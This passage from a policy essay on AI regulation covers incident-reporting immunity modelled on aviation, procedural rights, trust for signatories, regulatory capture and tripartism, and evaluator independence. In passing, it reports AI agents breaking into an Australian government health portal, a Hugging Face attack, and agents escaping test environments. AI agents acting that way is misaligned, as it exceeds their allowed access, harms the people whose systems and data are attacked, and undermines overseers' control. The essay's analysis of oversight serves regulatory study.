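The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way. A pilot who has made a mistake describes it to NASA. Analysts read the report, may call the pilot with questions, and warn the FAA or airlines about any urgent hazard. They then remove the identifying details, return a slip that proves the pilot reported, and add the report to a public database.

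The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. It waives the penalty for a violation it discovers another way if the pilot reported it within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years.

The system has received more than two million reports, so pilots evidently trust it. The number of accidents it has prevented is harder to estimate, because flying also became safer for many other reasons. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many pilots don't report it.

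In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI was late to notify Australia. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the breach among the admissions that followed the July news about Hugging Face. A government that learns of a breach late can't check promptly whether its citizens' data is safe, and it has good reason to wonder whether other incidents have gone unreported.

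A lower fine for prompt reports could persuade a developer to report an incident it would otherwise hide. Suppose the developer would lose 40 in fines and bad publicity by reporting, or 100 if it stayed silent and the incident came out. If the chance of the incident coming out is 3 in 10, the average loss from silence is 30, so the developer says nothing. If the lower fine reduces the loss from reporting to 20, the developer reports. Doubling the loss when an unreported incident comes out to 200 would have the same effect, but it would also give a developer that had honestly misjudged whether an incident was reportable much more reason to fight the regulator.

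The aviation rules wouldn't have protected OpenAI in the Medicare case, because they exclude accidents and crimes, and breaking into a government's computers is closer to those than to a near miss. The rules fit cases where an agent escapes its test environment and harms nobody. For serious breaches, a short legal deadline for telling the victim, with a smaller penalty for developers that meet it, would work better, because the victim shouldn't have to wait while the developer and its regulator negotiate about immunity.

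Anonymity would also work less well in AI than in aviation. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among hundreds of thousands, but a report about an agent that attacked a particular platform could identify one of a handful of companies. A regulator can't promise that no other authority will act. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state may well need to bring such a case, but developers will consider it when deciding whether to report another incident.

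Protecting companies from penalties for incidents they report weakens enforcement if the protection covers every incident. The regulator should therefore limit it to inadvertent incidents, withdraw it if the report is misleading, and still require the company to fix the cause. The regulator could also protect individual engineers who report a problem their company hasn't reported.

### Reasons, deadlines and appeals

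A company that doesn't know why a regulator is acting tends to guess at the reason, and often assumes a bad motive. Procedural rights reduce this suspicion and let the company correct mistakes before they lead to a wrongful finding. The regulator first puts its concerns in writing and sets a deadline for the reply. The company reads the evidence and responds, and the regulator then issues a decision that addresses the response. The company can ask an independent court to review that decision. If the decision restricts a product, it also states the conditions for lifting the restriction.

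In October 2026, the European Commission consulted on draft rules for some of these steps. The rules would apply to AI systems built into the largest online platforms and to systems whose developer also made the underlying model (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A chatbot that runs on its developer's own model would fall under these rules, while the implementing act from August covers the model itself. The Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

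Under the draft, a company can see the Commission's evidence only through outside advisers. This helps prevent the company's own staff from misusing any secrets that came from a rival or a business customer that complained, which makes it easier for others to come forward. But outside lawyers may not notice that an official has misread a technical log, while an engineer who worked on the model would see it at once. The Commission could let the advisers show named engineers selected technical passages that contain nobody else's secrets.

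Like the August act, the draft sets a five-year period for fines. Investigative steps restart the period, up to a maximum of ten years. Ten years is a long time in AI, and a company could still be defending a product it stopped selling long ago. A regulator that wants to avoid resentment should set itself much shorter deadlines for ordinary decisions, even if the law doesn't require them.

General EU law already requires the Commission to give reasons for its decisions and lets companies challenge them in court. A challenge doesn't automatically put a decision on hold, so a suspended developer has to ask the court separately for a pause and needs a quick answer.

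Regulators could probably reduce escalation most, for the least effort, by stating the conditions for lifting a restriction. Italy did this for ChatGPT, whereas the US government left Anthropic to find out in negotiations what would bring back Fable 5. These are only two cases, but survey research on Australian taxpayers also links fair treatment to willing compliance.

Giving a company the evidence and reasons behind a decision takes the regulator time and shows the company what the regulator hasn't found. In an emergency, the regulator can act first and give its reasons within a few days. It can also withhold the names of whistleblowers and the details of future tests. In both cases, the regulator can still tell the company what the accusation against it is.

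### Extra trust for signatories

The Commission's offer of "increased trust" to companies that sign the Code of Practice is meant to reduce disagreement about how they can prove they comply. If both sides accept the Code's methods, they argue less about what the law requires. The offer is also a reward, and rewards had advantages over punishment in some of the experiments with employers and workers.

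A signature alone is weak evidence that a company is honest, because a company that intends to cheat can also sign. In the earlier inspection game, where a violation gained the developer 20 and the fine was 100, an inspection rate of 0.2 was just enough to remove the expected gain from cheating. If the regulator halves the rate for signatories, cheating earns them 10 on average. A regulator that inspects signatories less often therefore needs a heavier penalty for breaking the Code or good information from another source, such as complaints from downstream companies.

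The Commission can offer trust in ways that don't reduce the chance of detection. It could ask signatories for less paperwork, answer their questions faster, or talk to them before it sends a formal request. It could also base the extra trust on a company's record, so that a developer that refused to sign but reported incidents promptly would earn it too. That would weaken the suspicion that the Commission punishes companies for rejecting a voluntary document.

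### Capture, and a seat for outside groups

All these measures bring regulators and developers closer together, and critics fear that closeness leads to regulatory capture. An official who has worked with the same executives for years may begin to see problems as they do, or hope for a job with them. Two common remedies are to rotate inspectors and to give them less discretion. But both remedies also destroy the familiarity that lets an inspector get tips from employees and tell a mistake from a lie.

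Ayres and Braithwaite propose adding a third party, an arrangement they call tripartism. An outside group, such as a union or a consumer organisation, would see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and be able to sue or prosecute if the regulator doesn't. A company trying to capture the regulator would then have to win over the outside group as well. That group could be captured too, so they want its role to be contestable, meaning that a rival group could replace it.

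The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a useful test of how much these measures depend on real powers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes it as a voluntary document signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Donald Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing".

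The accord gives outsiders a role but very little of the power Ayres and Braithwaite proposed for them. Evaluators see only what their contracts allow. Each company picks its evaluators and negotiates the terms, so an evaluator that asks for too much may lose the work to a more accommodating one. Because the accord is voluntary, outsiders also have no right to enforce it. A rival group can criticise a weak evaluation but has no right to replace the evaluator.

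Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do honest work, but these commercial ties give people who distrust Anthropic little reason to believe a favourable report.

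The accord has had some effect. OpenAI cited it when announcing its four evaluators, and a public promise gives critics something to hold a company to. The more serious objection is that the accord could take the place of a law. If politicians treat it as proof that the industry is under control, it will have reduced conflict mainly by removing the regulator from the dispute.

This result suggests that the presence of outsiders is a poor measure of independence. It doesn't refute Ayres and Braithwaite, because the accord leaves out the powers their reply depends on. A government could come closer to their proposal by having a public body accredit evaluators, assign them to companies and pay them from a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to depend less on payments from the companies they audit, and want an oversight body that inspects auditors and can withdraw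 their credentials, as the United States has for financial auditors.

Including outside groups has drawbacks too. More people would see sensitive files, and a group that opposes advanced AI altogether might block every settlement. The government could hold these groups to the same confidentiality rules as auditors, and let them challenge a settlement in court without giving them a veto. Developers would probably still dislike this arrangement more than the accord, so it could increase conflict at first. That may be acceptable if the regulator would otherwise stop asking difficult questions.

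### Less conflict without less detection

We can use the earlier exit example to identify, roughly, which measures reduce conflict only by requiring less of developers. The table starts from the version with a fine of 100 and shows what each developer earns if one part of the arrangement changes. The numbers are again invented.

| Change | Honest developer | Cheating developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −12.5 |
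| Auditors work on site and protect secrets, so the disruption from each inspection falls from 5 to 2 | 6.5 | −11 |
| The company can correct errors, so the rate of wrongful findings falls from 0.05 to 0.01 | 7 | −12.5 |
| The regulator inspects half as often, so the chance of an inspection falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | 7.5 | 8.75 |
| The company chooses whom auditors interview, so disruption falls from 5 to 2 and the chance of detecting a violation from 0.8 to 0.4 | 6.5 | 9 |

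Every change makes the honest developer better off and so less likely to fight, and halving the number of inspections helps it most. But under the changes in the last two rows, cheating earns more than honesty, so a developer that was honest only because honesty earned more would start to cheat. A regulator that chose the change that drew the fewest complaints would therefore halve inspections, even though this makes cheating more profitable than honesty.

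Secure access to files, written reasons, quick appeals and stated conditions for lifting an order reduce conflict while keeping detection strong. Protection for reporting near misses does too, and it brings in facts that an inspector might never find. Lists of approved interviewees, evaluators whom the company can replace, and immunity for serious breaches also reduce conflict, but they do so by making violations harder to find or lessening the consequences.

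METR's arrangement with Anthropic mostly keeps detection strong, though it excludes model architecture, which could make a risk that depends on the architecture harder to detect. Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI is harder to judge, because its effect on detection depends on how often OpenAI approves the extra interviews Apollo requests. Apollo could show this by publishing how many interviews it requested and how many OpenAI refused.
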